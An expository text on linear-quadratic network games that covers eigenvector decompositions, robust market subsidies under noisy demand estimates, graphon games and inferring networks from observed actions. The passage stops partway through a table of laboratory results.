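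With b = (3, 2) and β = −0.3, the equilibrium actions are (2.64, 1.21), while the actions with the highest total payoff are (2.81, 0.31). Because the actions are substitutes, each player's action harms the other. Each player ignores this harm, so together they do too much. If player 2 did much less and player 1 slightly more, the total payoff would rise from 4.21 to its maximum of 4.53, but player 2's own payoff would fall from 0.73 to 0.31.

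Substituting the actions with the best total back into the payoff gives ½ Σ_k p_k²/(1 − 2βλ_k), now with p_k = u_k · b. In equilibrium, the total is ½ Σ_k p_k²/(1 − βλ_k)². If the incentives follow a single component and t = βλ_k, the ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total is

(1 − t)²/(1 − 2t) = 1 + t²/(1 − 2t).

Under complements, this ratio is highest for the first component, where t equals r, the spectral radius of βG. The worst ratio is therefore (1 − r)²/(1 − 2r), the price of anarchy from the previous section. Positive incentives can produce this ratio because every entry of u1 is positive.

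Golub (2025), in *Eigenvalues in microeconomics*, instead gives the worst ratio as ((1 − r)/(1 − 2r))², which is too high. With two players, incentives of 1 and β = 0.4, each player chooses 1.67 in equilibrium, and their total payoff is 2.78. Total payoff is highest when each chooses 5, which gives 5·(1 + 0.4·5) − 12.5 = 2.5 per player, or 5 in total. The ratio is therefore 1.8, while the 2025 formula gives 9. The mistake was to count each payoff as half the squared action, which is true only when players choose best responses. Golub's April 2026 revision of the essay gives the correct formula.

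The formula doesn't hold for substitutes. In a triangle with β = −0.2, βλ_k is −0.4 for the equal pattern and 0.2 for the others, which gives ratios of only 1.09 and 1.07. The formula would again give 1.8, because r is 0.4.

### Several activities, or new links

People often take part in several related activities, and a policy aimed at one affects the others. Kor and Zhou give the example of crime and drug use, each of which tends to increase the other. In their model, each player chooses an action for every activity, and the same network links the players in all activities. A matrix Φ describes how the activities interact for a single player. Its entries are positive for activities that replace each other and negative for those that reinforce each other.

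The solution again separates into components, now one for each pairing of an eigenvector of Φ with an eigenvector of G. If their eigenvalues are φ and λ, working through the best responses gives an amplification factor of 1/(1 + φ − βλ), and the component's weight in total payoff is

½ (1 + φ)/(1 + φ − βλ)².

The weight is largest for the lowest φ and the highest βλ. With a large budget, the division between activities therefore depends only on Φ, and the division between players only on G. If two activities are complements, the lowest eigenvalue of Φ has eigenvector (1, 1), so the planner divides the budget equally between them. If they are substitutes, the eigenvector is (1, −1), so the planner promotes one activity and discourages the other.

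A planner may be unable to influence some activities, such as an illegal market. Suppose two activities reinforce each other, with φ = −0.2 for (1, 1) and 0.2 for (1, −1), and that βλ1 = 0.4. If the planner can influence both, each unit of a large budget adds 2.5 to the total payoff. If the planner can influence only one, the change is an equal mixture of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each unit adds 1.72, a loss of 31 percent. Kor and Zhou show that when activities reinforce each other, the loss is proportional to the number of activities the planner cannot influence. When activities replace each other, nothing is lost if the planner can influence at least two, since raising one and lowering the other is enough. With a small budget, each additional activity the planner can influence adds less than the one before, whether activities reinforce or replace each other.

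The planner might instead change the network, for example by introducing people to each other or assigning them to the same project. This changes G, and with it the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, so a large change requires solving the game again. For a small change, we can add up the effects on both players' incentives. If w = ½, strengthening the link between i and j by a small amount h raises the total payoff by approximately

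βh (c_i a_j + c_j a_i),

where c = (I − βG)⁻¹a. Player j's action determines how much i's incentive rises, and c_i measures how much that rise adds to the total payoff.

In the star with β = 0.25 and equal incentives of 1, strengthening a link between the centre and an outer player by 0.01 adds about 0.045 to a total payoff of 9.11. Creating a link of weight 0.01 between two outer players adds 0.026. If both changes cost the same, a planner who can make either should strengthen the centre's links first. Changing links also affects the value of changing incentives, and vice versa. In separate work, Kor and Zhou have studied planners who do both.

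## A market of three hundred products known only from noisy estimates

Unlike the planner of the eleven-player network, the operator of a large online marketplace does not know every link. Its 300 products form 44,850 pairs, and sales data give only a rough estimate of how the price of one product affects demand for another. *Robust Market Interventions* (Galeotti, Golub and colleagues, 2026) shows that the operator can still choose subsidies that reliably do good, provided that a few patterns in demand are strong enough to stand out from the errors in these estimates.

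### Prices as actions

Each firm sells one product and chooses its price, p_i. Demand is q = q̄ + Mp, where M_ij is the change in demand for product i when the price of product j rises by one unit. Two products are substitutes, like two phones, if M_ij is positive, and complements, like a phone and its earbuds, if it is negative. We can choose the units of each product so that M_ii = −1. Consumers maximise the value of what they buy minus what they pay, so M is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues.

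A firm with unit cost c_i earns q_i(p_i − c_i). Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives q_i = p_i − c_i, so in these units every firm's margin equals the quantity it sells. Solving for the price gives the best response

p_i = (q̄_i + c_i)/2 + ½ Σ_{j≠i} M_ij p_j.

This is the best response of a linear-quadratic network game with β = ½ and G = M + I, except that G can now have negative entries. When a rival phone becomes more expensive, a phone maker gains customers and raises its own price, so the prices of substitute products are strategic complements. The prices of complementary products are strategic substitutes, because a firm loses customers and lowers its price when a complement becomes more expensive.

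In matrix form the best responses are (I − M)p = q̄ + c. If costs change by Δc, prices change by

Δp = (I − M)⁻¹ Δc,

or, one component at a time,

u_k · Δp = (u_k · Δc) / (1 − λ_k),

where λ_k is now an eigenvalue of M. The ratio 1/(1 − λ_k) is the pass-through, the part of a cost change that reaches the price. It is half the amplification factor of the game, because only half of a cost change enters a firm's standalone incentive. A monopolist with no related products has λ = −1 and passes on half of any cost increase. Since no λ_k is positive, pass-through always lies between 0 and 1.

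### Eigenbundles

*Taxes and Market Power*, an earlier paper by Galeotti, Golub and colleagues on the same pricing game, calls the eigenvectors of M eigenbundles. The kth eigenbundle is a basket with u_k(i) units of product i, where a negative entry means selling the product. A tax on one eigenbundle changes the price of that eigenbundle and no other.

The paper's example has a video game, a word processor and a computer. The video game and the word processor are unrelated, and each complements the computer, with M_ij = −1/√2 for both of those pairs.

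| Eigenbundle (game, word processor, computer) | Eigenvalue | Pass-through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.71, −0.71, 0) | −1 | 1/2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | −2 | 1/3 |

If all three costs rise together, each firm loses customers because its complements become more expensive, so it holds its own price down and little of the increase reaches buyers. If the computer's cost rises while the other two fall, the firms' reactions reinforce the change and all of it reaches buyers. A cost increase of 1 for the computer alone is an equal mixture of these two cases. It raises the computer's price by 0.67 and lowers the other two prices by 0.24 each.

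A planner who wants to help consumers without spending anything should therefore tax baskets with low pass-through, where firms bear most of the tax, and subsidise those with high pass-through. If the three products sell in equal quantities, the best small scheme of this kind subsidises the game and the word processor by 1 cent each and taxes the computer by 2 cents. The prices of the game and the word processor fall by 1.14 cents each and the computer's rises by 1.80 cents, so someone who buys one of each saves 0.47 cents.

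### Who gains from a subsidy

Total surplus is the value of the goods to consumers minus the cost of producing them. Consumers buy each product until one more unit is worth exactly its price, so an extra unit of product i adds p_i − c_i to total surplus. The effect of a small subsidy is therefore the sum of margins times quantity changes. Margins equal quantities before the subsidy, so

ΔW = q · Δq = q · MΔp.

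A subsidy of s_i per unit lowers firm i's cost, so Δc = −s and Δp = −(I − M)⁻¹s. Substituting this and splitting the result into components gives

ΔW = Σ_k (u_k · q)(u_k · s) · |λ_k| / (1 + |λ_k|).

The products (u_k · q)(u_k · s) add up to q · s, the cost of the subsidy. Each euro spent along component k therefore raises total surplus by |λ_k|/(1 + |λ_k|), which is never negative. In the 2025 version of his essay, Golub gives the formula with the opposite sign, which would mean that subsidising a monopolist lowers total surplus. The April 2026 revision corrects the sign in the component formula but not in the matrix formula.

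The same method gives the gains to consumers and firms. Consumers gain −q · Δp, or 1/(1 + |λ_k|) per euro. Each firm's profit is the square of its quantity, so firms together gain 2q · Δq, or 2|λ_k|/(1 + |λ_k|) per euro.

| Eigenvalue | Consumers' gain per euro | Firms' gain per euro | Net gain after the euro spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
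| −185 | 0.005 | 1.99 | 0.995 |

In every row, the consumers' gain plus half the firms' gain equals 1. A euro of subsidy can therefore add at most 2 euros to the combined gains of consumers and firms without making consumers worse off. The tax scheme for the computer spends nothing, so by the same identity firms lose twice what consumers gain, and total surplus falls by 0.47 cents. A planner who cares only about consumers would favor this scheme, while one who cares about everybody would oppose it.

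Along a component with a large eigenvalue, prices hardly move, but demand responds so strongly that quantities rise a lot. Each firm sets its price without considering that a higher price also reduces demand for complementary products. When there are many such products, all of them sell far too little, so a small intervention has a large effect.

### Three hundred products in three families

Golub illustrates the problem with 300 products in three families (A, B and C) of 100 each. Within a family, raising one product's price reduces demand for every other product as much as it reduces demand for that product. Products in different families are substitutes, with M_ij = 0.15 between A and B, 0.7 between A and C and 0.6 between B and C.

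Any pattern that adds up to zero within each family has eigenvalue 0, because only the total price of a family affects demand. There are 297 independent patterns of this kind. The other three eigenvectors are constant within families, and we can find them from a three-by-three matrix. The table gives each product's entry in these eigenvectors, multiplied by 10. The last column shows how much of the squared length of q each component contains if all products sell in equal quantities.

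| Eigenvalue | A | B | C | Net gain per euro | Share of equal quantities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −185.1 | 0.53 | 0.42 | −0.73 | 0.995 | 1.6% |
| −114.8 | 0.65 | −0.76 | 0.03 | 0.991 | 0.3% |
| −0.07 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.066 | 98.1% |

Subsidising every product equally is a poor policy in this market, because almost all the money goes to the third component and the net gain is about 8 cents per euro. Subsidising A and B while taxing C, in the proportions of the first component, gains 99.5 cents per euro. However, for each euro of net spending, the operator must pay out 4.35 euros in subsidies and collect 3.35 euros in tax.

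Suppose the operator sees only M + E, where E is a symmetric matrix of independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the effect of a product's own price. The estimate of an entry of 0.15 then has the wrong sign 44 percent of the time, and even the estimate of an entry of −1 has the wrong sign 16 percent of the time.

Treating the estimates as exact would be a serious mistake because the errors spread the 297 zero eigenvalues between roughly −35 and 35, and one of them will usually fall within 0.1 of 1. For that eigenvalue, the formula 1/(1 − λ) gives a pass-through of more than 10 in absolute value, although true pass-through cannot exceed 1.

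The strongest pattern survives the noise because it combines all 90,000 entries of the matrix. For any pattern u chosen in advance, the errors change the sum Σ_i Σ_j M_ij u(i)u(j) by only about 1.4 in either direction. For the pattern that best fits the errors, they change it by about 2√300 ≈ 35, while the true pattern's sum is −185. Golub gives rougher figures of 200 for the eigenvalue and 30 for the noise. With either set of figures, the signal is more than five times the noise.

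### The Davis–Kahan theorem

A matrix can keep its large eigenvalues when we add errors to it and still have quite different eigenvectors. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the eigenvectors can turn. In the form that Golub states, the sine of the angle between the true eigenvector and the estimated one is at most

2‖E‖ / gap,

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the errors and the gap is the distance from the true eigenvalue to the nearest other one. If two eigenvalues are close, small errors can mix their eigenvectors, as slightly unequal links did on the ring. The theorem also applies to a group of eigenvectors. It then limits how far the whole space they span can tilt, and only the gap between the group and the remaining eigenvalues matters.

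For the 300 products this guarantee is weak. The gap between the first two eigenvalues is 70.3, so the bound on the sine is 69.3/70.3 = 0.99, which allows an angle of 80 degrees. For the first two components together, the gap is 114.7 and the largest possible angle is 37 degrees. The theorem allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors, and independent errors rotate the components far less. A formula for random matrices, used again below, gives a typical angle of about five degrees for the first component. At that angle, a subsidy along the estimated pattern would return about 99 cents per euro, typically give or take 4 cents, if the operator knows the quantities.

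The components the operator can recover are also the ones worth subsidising, which Golub calls a remarkable coincidence. It depends on the operator's goal, because an operator who wanted to help consumers directly would need the components with small eigenvalues, which can't be recovered from the noisy estimates.

### When robust subsidies exist

Galeotti and colleagues prove a theorem about this strategy in large markets. The operator follows a rule that converts noisy estimates of M and q into subsidies and taxes. A rule is robust if it succeeds with probability close to 1 in every market the operator considers possible, so the operator doesn't need to judge which of these markets is more likely.

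The significant structure condition requires a threshold b that grows without limit as the number of products n grows. The ratio ‖E‖/b, where E is the matrix of errors in M, must tend to zero. Some eigenvalues of M must be at least b in absolute value, and a fixed share of q must lie along their eigenvectors. The errors in q must not be of a larger order than q itself.

Under this condition, for any spending target and any small ε > 0, when n is large enough there is a rule that spends almost exactly the target, adds at least 2 − ε euros to the gains of consumers and firms for each euro spent, and changes each household's surplus by less than ε. Almost all the gain goes to firms, but the operator could collect part of it in fixed fees and share it out.

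The rule keeps the estimated eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed three quarters of b, projects the estimated quantities onto them and scales the result to meet the budget. It does not require gaps between individual eigenvalues. The space spanned by the estimated eigenvectors lies almost entirely within the space spanned by the true eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed half of b. Every direction in that larger space returns nearly 1 euro net, so it doesn't matter if estimation errors mix those directions. An earlier draft by Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2024) described the structure less generally, as a single large component plus a remainder.

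Errors in the quantities q are also harmless, because they spread over all n directions and only a small part of them falls in the few directions that the rule uses. There are few such directions because the eigenvalues of M add up to −n, so at most n/b of them can be as large as b in magnitude.

Large eigenvalues arise when many categories of products complement each other. Suppose each category has two products, with M_ij = 0.2 within a category and −0.1 between categories. With 300 products, the lowest eigenvalue is −30.6, smaller in magnitude than the noise of 35, and only about two thirds of the estimated eigenvector's squared length lies along the true eigenvector. With 3,000 products, the eigenvalue is −300.6, the noise is 110 and the share is 97 percent. The larger market has a hundred times as many pairs to estimate, but its main pattern is much easier to detect because the eigenvalue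 grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n. All entries of this pattern are equal, so the operator should subsidise every product.

The theorem covers only small subsidies, and it assumes that demand for each product is locally linear in that product's own price. Without this assumption the formula for total surplus still holds, but a subsidy on one eigenbundle can change the prices of others. The operator would then also have to estimate the curvature of demand.

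### Markets without large-scale structure

Galeotti and colleagues simulate a market of 256 products that belong to two competing ecosystems, such as two game consoles with their games and accessories. Products are complements within an ecosystem and substitutes across ecosystems, but the operator does not know which ecosystem each product belongs to. The main eigenvalue is −(1 + b). For each value of b, they draw 500 sets of errors.

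The results change sharply when b is close to √256 = 16. When b is well below 16, the estimated pattern is no closer to the true one than a random vector, the median net gain is close to zero, and in some draws the subsidies reduce total surplus. When b is well above 16, the operator identifies the two ecosystems almost perfectly and gains nearly 1 euro net per euro spent.

A better rule for choosing subsidies would not always help. The paper constructs markets in which one of several patterns has a large eigenvalue and the others have eigenvalues close to zero, and the estimates look the same whichever pattern has the large one. Whatever subsidies the operator chooses, the net gain averaged over these markets is close to 1 divided by the number of patterns, so in at least one market the gain is no higher than this average. With 65,536 products, the construction has 16 patterns, and no rule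 can guarantee a net gain of more than about 6 cents per euro.

Subsidies can still work in some markets without significant structure. If the operator knew that all products were unrelated, each euro would return 50 cents net however it was spent. But the operator cannot rule out markets where subsidies fail.

Even when the structure is strong, no rule can guarantee consumers any fixed share of the spending in all such markets, because prices hardly move along the components that the operator can identify.

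Whether real markets have significant structure is an open question. Pellegrino's well-known empirical model treats each product as a bundle of characteristics, so buying more of one product always makes the others less valuable. This rules out complements, which are goods that people like to use together, such as tennis rackets and balls. Galeotti and colleagues prove that this treatment also keeps the eigenvalues of M bounded, and they found that the leading eigenvalues were small with Pellegrino's data and parameters. This is weak evidence against structure in real markets, because the model excludes the complements that would create it.

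In the proposed test, the operator designs subsidies from one sample of data, then calculates their effect using an independent sample, treating its estimates as exact. If the structure is significant, the predicted net gain should be close to 1 euro per euro spent. A much lower figure suggests that the subsidies were fitted to noise.

### Random networks with one added pattern

In the market, the firms respond to the true M and only the operator's estimates are noisy. Shende, Vasal and Vishwanath (2021), in *A Phase Transition in Large Network Games*, study a network whose links are themselves random. Their interaction matrix is

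G = X + θuuᵀ,

where X is a large symmetric matrix of independent random entries with mean zero, u is a pattern of length 1 and θ is its strength. The entries of X have variance σ²/n, so its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2σ to 2σ. (The paper gives half this variance for the off-diagonal entries, which does not match the interval.)

The largest eigenvalue of G depends on θ. As n grows, it tends to θ + σ²/θ if θ exceeds σ, and otherwise to 2σ, the same as without the pattern. The share of the leading eigenvector's squared length that lies along u tends to

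1 − σ²/θ² if θ > σ, and to 0 otherwise.

At θ = 2σ the share is already 75 percent. Simulations with 2,000 players closely follow this curve. With σ = √300 and θ = 185, the same formula gives the five-degree angle for the 300 products. It also explains why the simulated market changes at b = √n.

Shende and colleagues conclude that an outside influence on a network affects equilibrium only if it is stronger than a critical level. They compare this to a social tipping point and suggest applications to social media influencers and crime. The conclusion depends on two special assumptions: all standalone incentives are zero, and the curvature of each player's cost puts the game exactly at the point where feedback stops converging. The equilibrium is then a multiple of the leading eigenvector, so a threshold for the eigenvector is also a threshold for actions. Actions must also be non-negative,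 but near the threshold the leading eigenvector has entries of both signs.

In an ordinary game with incentives b and |β|λ1 below 1, the threshold disappears from the actions. Suppose b = u, σ = 1 and β = 0.4. For large n, the equilibrium's projection onto u is

g / (1 − βθg), with g = (1 − √(1 − 4β²σ²)) / (2β²σ²) = 1.25.

The response is 1.25 when θ = 0 and 1.67 when θ = 0.5, half the critical strength. The added pattern raises the response by a third even though the leading eigenvector contains no trace of it, because equilibrium depends on all the components, which together reflect the pattern although none shows it clearly. The threshold therefore limits what an observer can learn from the leading eigenvector, but it limits the pattern's effect on behaviour only when that eigenvector dominates the equilibrium.

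### Very many players

Random links matter less when each player has many of them. Parise and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Graphon games*, describe a large network by a function W(x, y), called a graphon, in which x and y are positions between 0 and 1. To draw a network of N players, give each a random position and link each pair with probability W(x, y). In the limit there is a player at every position, and the linear-quadratic equilibrium satisfies

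a(x) = b(x) + β ∫ W(x, y) a(y) dy.

The integral replaces the sum over neighbours, and each link in the finite network has weight 1/N. W has eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, and the eigenfunctions are patterns over positions instead of over a list of players. The amplification factor is again 1/(1 − βλ).

In one of their examples, a quarter of the players are red and the rest are blue. Two players of the same colour are linked with probability 0.8 and two of different colours with probability 0.1. With β = 0.8 and every incentive equal to 1, the equation for the limit reduces to two:

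red: r = 1 + 0.8·(0.8 · 0.25 r + 0.1 · 0.75 s)

blue: s = 1 + 0.8·(0.1 · 0.25 r + 0.8 · 0.75 s).

The solution is 1.33 for red players and 1.97 for blue ones, who have more neighbours. Actions vary noticeably within each colour in networks drawn with 16 players, but are nearly the same in those with 250.

This happens because the graphon has only two nonzero eigenvalues, 0.60 and 0.20, and the random links add a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at most about 0.8/√N. That bound is 0.20 for 16 players, as large as the graphon's second eigenvalue, but only 0.05 for 250 players.

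Parise and Ozdaglar show that a planner who knows only the graphon can choose a plan that performs almost as well in a large network as the best plan for that network. When players belong to a few communities, the planner needs to choose only one change per community. If the players also know only the graphon, the graphon equilibrium is still approximately an equilibrium for them.

These results require the number of links per player to grow with the population. Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, prove convergence when the expected number of links per player grows faster than the logarithm of N, provided that each link's weight rises to compensate for the missing ones. A ring does not qualify, because every player has two neighbours regardless of population size. If each link has weight 1/N, the graphon of a growing ring is zero everywhere, so the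 limit contains no interaction. The waves on a ring come from its local links, which a graphon does not capture because it describes only large-scale structure.

Convergence can also be slow. For networks drawn from a graphon with suitably smooth blocks, Neuman and Tuschmann bound the distance between the two equilibria by a multiple of (log N / N)^(1/4). Halving this bound takes more than 16 times as many players.

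### Incentives that change over time

Neuman and Tuschmann also let incentives and actions vary over a fixed period, possibly at random. Before the game begins, the planner chooses how to change each player's incentive at every moment, subject to a limit on the total of the squared changes. For concave payoffs, the equilibrium is unique under a condition that becomes |β|λ1 < 1 in the linear-quadratic game, where λ1 is now the largest eigenvalue of the graphon.

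Proving that a best plan exists is harder than in a game played once, because a plan now consists of infinitely many numbers and the usual continuity argument no longer works. Neuman and Tuschmann instead look for a plan and a list of actions that are best responses to each other. The plan in such a pair is not necessarily the best one, because a planner who takes actions as given will generally choose differently from one who anticipates how players will react. Their general theorem also requires payoffs that curve downwards in the incentive, a condition that the basic linear-quadratic payoff does not meet because it is linear in b_i.

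They solve the linear-quadratic case separately, using principal components. Within each component, the best change is a multiple of the existing incentives. If a component of the incentives rises in the morning and falls at night, the planner makes that cycle larger or smaller without changing its timing. If the graphon has only a few non-zero eigenvalues, the planner's problem stays small however many players there are.

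## What observed actions reveal about the network

So far, we have worked out actions from a known network or from noisy estimates of its links. Researchers often observe the actions instead and have to infer the network. For example, a school can record how long each pupil studies, but not whose example each pupil follows. A single observation of all n actions is not enough to identify the network, because even a symmetric network has n(n − 1)/2 possible links. But if incentives change between observations, the players' actions vary together in ways that depend on the network.

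### The covariance of equilibrium actions

Suppose the same players play many times on the same symmetric network. Each time, every player's incentive is a new random draw with variance σ², independent of the other players' incentives. The average incentive may differ between players, because a covariance depends only on deviations from the average. Each deviation in b produces a deviation of (I − βG)⁻¹ times that size in a, so

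Cov(a) = (I − βG)⁻¹ · σ²I · (I − βG)⁻¹ = σ²(I − βG)⁻².

This matrix has the same eigenvectors as G. Its eigenvalue for u_k is σ²/(1 − βλ_k)², which is the variance of the incentives times the square of the amplification factor. A statistician can therefore find the network's principal components by computing those of the action data, without knowing the network.

The order of the statistical components depends on the sign of β. On the ring of 14 with β = 0.4 and σ = 1, the constant pattern has a variance of 25 and the alternating pattern has a variance of 0.31. With β = −0.4, these variances swap, so the first statistical component is the last principal component of the network. In a connected network, the entries of the first statistical component all have the same sign under complements and mixed signs under substitutes, so an observer can use them to tell which case applies.

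Correlations between players' actions are a poor guide to who is linked, because the actions of players who are not directly linked are also correlated. On this ring with β = 0.4, the correlation is 0.80 for neighbours, 0.55 for players two steps apart, and 0.35 for players three steps apart.

### From the covariance back to the links

A common remedy is to invert the covariance matrix, which removes indirect correlations in many statistical models. In this game the inverse is

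Cov(a)⁻¹ = (I − 2βG + β²G²)/σ².

The matrix G² counts walks of length two, so the inverse still has non-zero entries for unlinked players with a common neighbour. Taking the square root removes them. When the spectral radius of βG is below 1, every 1 − βλ_k is positive, and a matrix with positive eigenvalues has only one symmetric square root whose eigenvalues are also positive. Call this root R:

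R = Cov(a)^(−1/2) = (I − βG)/σ.

Because G has a zero diagonal, every diagonal entry of R equals 1/σ. This gives us σ, and then βG = I − σR.

In the two-player game with β = 0.5 and σ = 1, each action has a variance of 2.22 and their covariance is 1.78. The matrix R has 1 on its diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so σ = 1 and the link has strength βg12 = 0.5. The data determine only this product, because doubling every link weight and halving β would not change any action.

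The condition on the spectral radius is essential because, without it, β = 2 and σ = 1 would give the same covariance of equilibrium actions as β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. Symmetry also matters, because reversing every link of a directed ring leaves the covariance unchanged, so one cannot infer from it who follows whom. For asymmetric matrices in general, the statistical components are the action patterns of the singular value decomposition, and the matching incentive patterns cannot be recovered from the covariance.

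Even when both conditions hold, the method needs a lot of data. The correlation between two linked players is 2β/(1 + β²), or about 0.2 when β = 0.1. With 50 observations, its standard error is about 0.14, so the correlation is hard to distinguish from zero.

Errors in recording the actions add the same variance to every component, which matters most where the true variance is small. On the ring with β = 0.4, an error variance of 0.3 barely changes the constant pattern's variance of 25 but nearly doubles the alternating pattern's variance of 0.31. The estimate of 1 − βλ for the alternating pattern then falls from 1.8 to 1.28. Discarding low-variance components as noise would be even worse, because they carry much of the information about individual links.

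### When linked players have similar incentives

Friends often have similar tastes, a tendency known as homophily. Rossi, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games*, represent it by giving the incentives a covariance of (I − hG)⁻¹, where a higher h makes linked players more alike. The variance of the actions along u_k becomes

1 / [(1 − βλ_k)²(1 − hλ_k)].

The statistical components are still the eigenvectors of G, but their variances now reflect both interaction and similarity in incentives. For example, two players' actions have a correlation of 0.8 if the players ignore each other but their incentives have a correlation of 0.8, or if their incentives are independent and β = 0.5. Data on their actions alone cannot distinguish these cases, however much of it there is.

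Similar incentives can also hide an interaction. Suppose that β = −0.5 and the two incentives again have a correlation of 0.8. The game damps the sum pattern and amplifies the difference pattern just enough to make the actions uncorrelated. The square-root method would therefore detect no link between the two players.

If incentives are independent and have equal variances, the diagonal entries of R are equal. In less regular networks, unequal entries can therefore show that at least one of these conditions fails. For example, suppose the players in the star with four outer players do not interact, but their incentives have h = 0.4. The diagonal entry is then 0.89 for the centre and 0.97 for each outer player. On a ring, all players have the same position, so the diagonal is constant whether or not the incentives are independent.

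### A planner who chooses the variances

The covariance of incentives can also be a policy choice. Galeotti and colleagues consider a planner who cannot change the average incentives but can change how they vary, for example by making shocks to different players more or less alike. When total payoff is w times the sum of squared actions, its expected value is

w Σ_k α_k [(average of u_k · b)² + Var(u_k · b)], with α_k = 1/(1 − βλ_k)².

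Proposition 4 applies when rotating or reflecting a distribution of incentives around its average does not change its cost. A cost that depends only on the sum of the players' variances meets this condition. If w is positive and the game has complements, the best plan gives the first component at least as much variance as the second, the second at least as much as the third, and so on. Switching from complements to substitutes reverses the order, as does making w negative, which means the planner dislikes variation in actions.

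To prove the result, suppose that w is positive, actions are complements, and a plan gives u1 a variance of v1 and u2 a larger variance, v2. Exchanging the two variances is a reflection, so it leaves the plan's cost unchanged. It also raises the expected payoff by w(α1 − α2)(v2 − v1), which is positive, so the original plan was not the best one.

In the two-player game with w = ½, suppose the planner can give one component a variance of 3 and the other a variance of 1. Each player's incentive has a variance of 2 either way, so the choice only affects whether the incentives' correlation is 0.5 or −0.5. With β = 0.5, the positive correlation adds 6.22 to the expected total payoff and the negative one adds 2.67. With β = −0.5, these figures swap.

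A researcher who assumed independent incentives would overestimate β under this planner. With β = 0.5 and the positive correlation, the variance of actions is 27 times as large along the sum as along the difference. The researcher would attribute this entire ratio to interaction and estimate β as 0.68.

### Estimating networks from records of behaviour

Real data sets often have too few observations for the square-root formula. Leng and colleagues study 182 households in an Indian village using 31 decisions, such as how many rooms and beds to have. A covariance matrix from 31 observations of 182 players has no inverse, so Leng and colleagues estimate the network and the incentives together. They choose a symmetric, non-negative G and a list of incentives for each decision that nearly satisfy the equilibrium equation, with penalties to keep the link weights and incentives small. A second version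 replaces the penalty on incentives with one on differences between linked players' incentives, to allow for homophily.

The tests of the method used simulated networks of 20 players with 50 games each, all with strategic complements. Links were easier to find when the spectral radius of βG was higher and the network was less dense. At a spectral radius of 0.6, the estimated incentives explained between 91 and 98 percent of the variation in the true ones. The simulations added noise to the incentives but not to the recorded actions, so they left out the measurement problem described above.

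The results on real data are much weaker. The usual score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results for the better of the two versions of Leng and colleagues' method. Graphical lasso is a standard method that estimates an inverse covariance matrix with many zeros.

| Data | Correlation | Graphical lasso | Leng and colleagues | Rossi and colleagues |
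| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One Indian village | 0.525 | 0.564 | 0.576 | |
| Trade between 235 countries | 0.523 | 0.570 | 0.677 | |
| Five Indian villages | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.579 | 0.632 |
| Yelp reviewers | 0.622 | 0.652 | 0.680 | 0.706 |

For the single village, the best score is only slightly better than guessing. Leng and colleagues report the settings that best matched the known friendships, which a researcher without those data could not find. The best β was 0.1 for one version and 2.6 for the other. Since they scale the link weights so that λ1 is at least 1, a β of 2.6 violates their assumption that the spectral radius of βG is below 1. We therefore learn little about the strength of interaction from the village data.

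The trade data show a clearer gain. Here the method uses countries' imports and exports of 96 products in 2008 as the actions, and is tested on how well it recovers who traded with whom in 2002. The best fit has a negative β, a case for which the two standard methods are unsuitable. A third application, to 37 Swiss referendums, has no known network for comparison, but the estimated links roughly group the 26 cantons into French-speaking cantons, German-speaking cantons and five very conservative ones.

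This work began a line of research that has since moved away from assuming a particular payoff. Rossi and colleagues train a neural network on groups whose actions and links are both known, then use it to predict links in groups where only the actions are known. They suggest that a government could survey friendships in a small population and extend the results to a larger one. In simulations, the method worked for both complements and substitutes without β as an input.

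Rossi and colleagues trained their method on 40 of the Indian villages and tested it on five. The score of 0.632 has a standard error of 0.017, so the improvement over older methods is probably real but small. Part of the improvement may come from learning what village networks usually look like, which the older methods cannot do. The training and test networks were also similar in kind, and Rossi and colleagues leave open whether the method works on unfamiliar kinds. They also do not guarantee that only one network fits the actions.

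### Changing incentives and watching the response

Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Strategic Interactions in Network Games Under Decaying Active Probing*, collect more informative data by intervening in the game. They study players who, in each round, choose the best response to the previous round's actions. If incentives stay fixed, actions settle and further rounds provide no new information. The researcher therefore adds small random changes, or probes, to some players' incentives. An electricity company could do this with temporary rebates for selected households.

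Subtracting one round from the next removes the unknown incentives:

a(t+1) − a(t) = βG[a(t) − a(t−1)] + change in the probes.

The researcher knows the probes and observes the actions, so an ordinary regression recovers βG. G doesn't have to be symmetric, because the order of events shows who responds to whom. Similar incentives among players don't distort the estimate, as long as those incentives stay fixed.

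The probes must reach every pattern, directly or through the links. In the star, probing only the centre never creates differences between the outer players, so it cannot reveal all the links. Probing three of the four outer players is enough. In the ring of 14 players, probing one player fails because most eigenvalues occur twice, but probing two neighbours works.

Xin and colleagues prove that the regression recovers the matrix exactly after finitely many rounds if there is no noise in the players' decisions. With noise, the estimates converge to the true matrix, and a method that favours sparse networks eventually identifies exactly which links exist. The probes shrink over time, so they do not permanently disturb the game, but they shrink very slowly. At the rate used in the noisy simulation, they are still about 90 percent of their original size after 1,000 rounds.

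That simulation has six players and 11 true links, and the researcher probes everyone. The sparse method finds exactly those 11 links, while ordinary least squares gives 27. But the comparison counts any estimated weight above 0.001 in size as a link, and the smallest true weight is 0.09. A higher cut-off might have removed many of the false links. Xin and colleagues do not test the method on real people, who may not choose best responses.

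### Do people play the equilibrium?

There is little laboratory evidence on this question, and the two most detailed experiments have conflicting results. In *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games* (Gallo and Yan, 2015), 234 people recruited online played a game of complements for 40 rounds. Every player had a standalone incentive of 20, and players changed positions at random after each round. The table compares equilibrium effort with average effort in the last ten rounds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

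| Network | Position | Equilibrium | Average effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring of 9 | Any | 25 | 29.3 |
| Wheel of 9 | Hub | 44 | 51.0 |
| | Rim | 31 | 34.9 |
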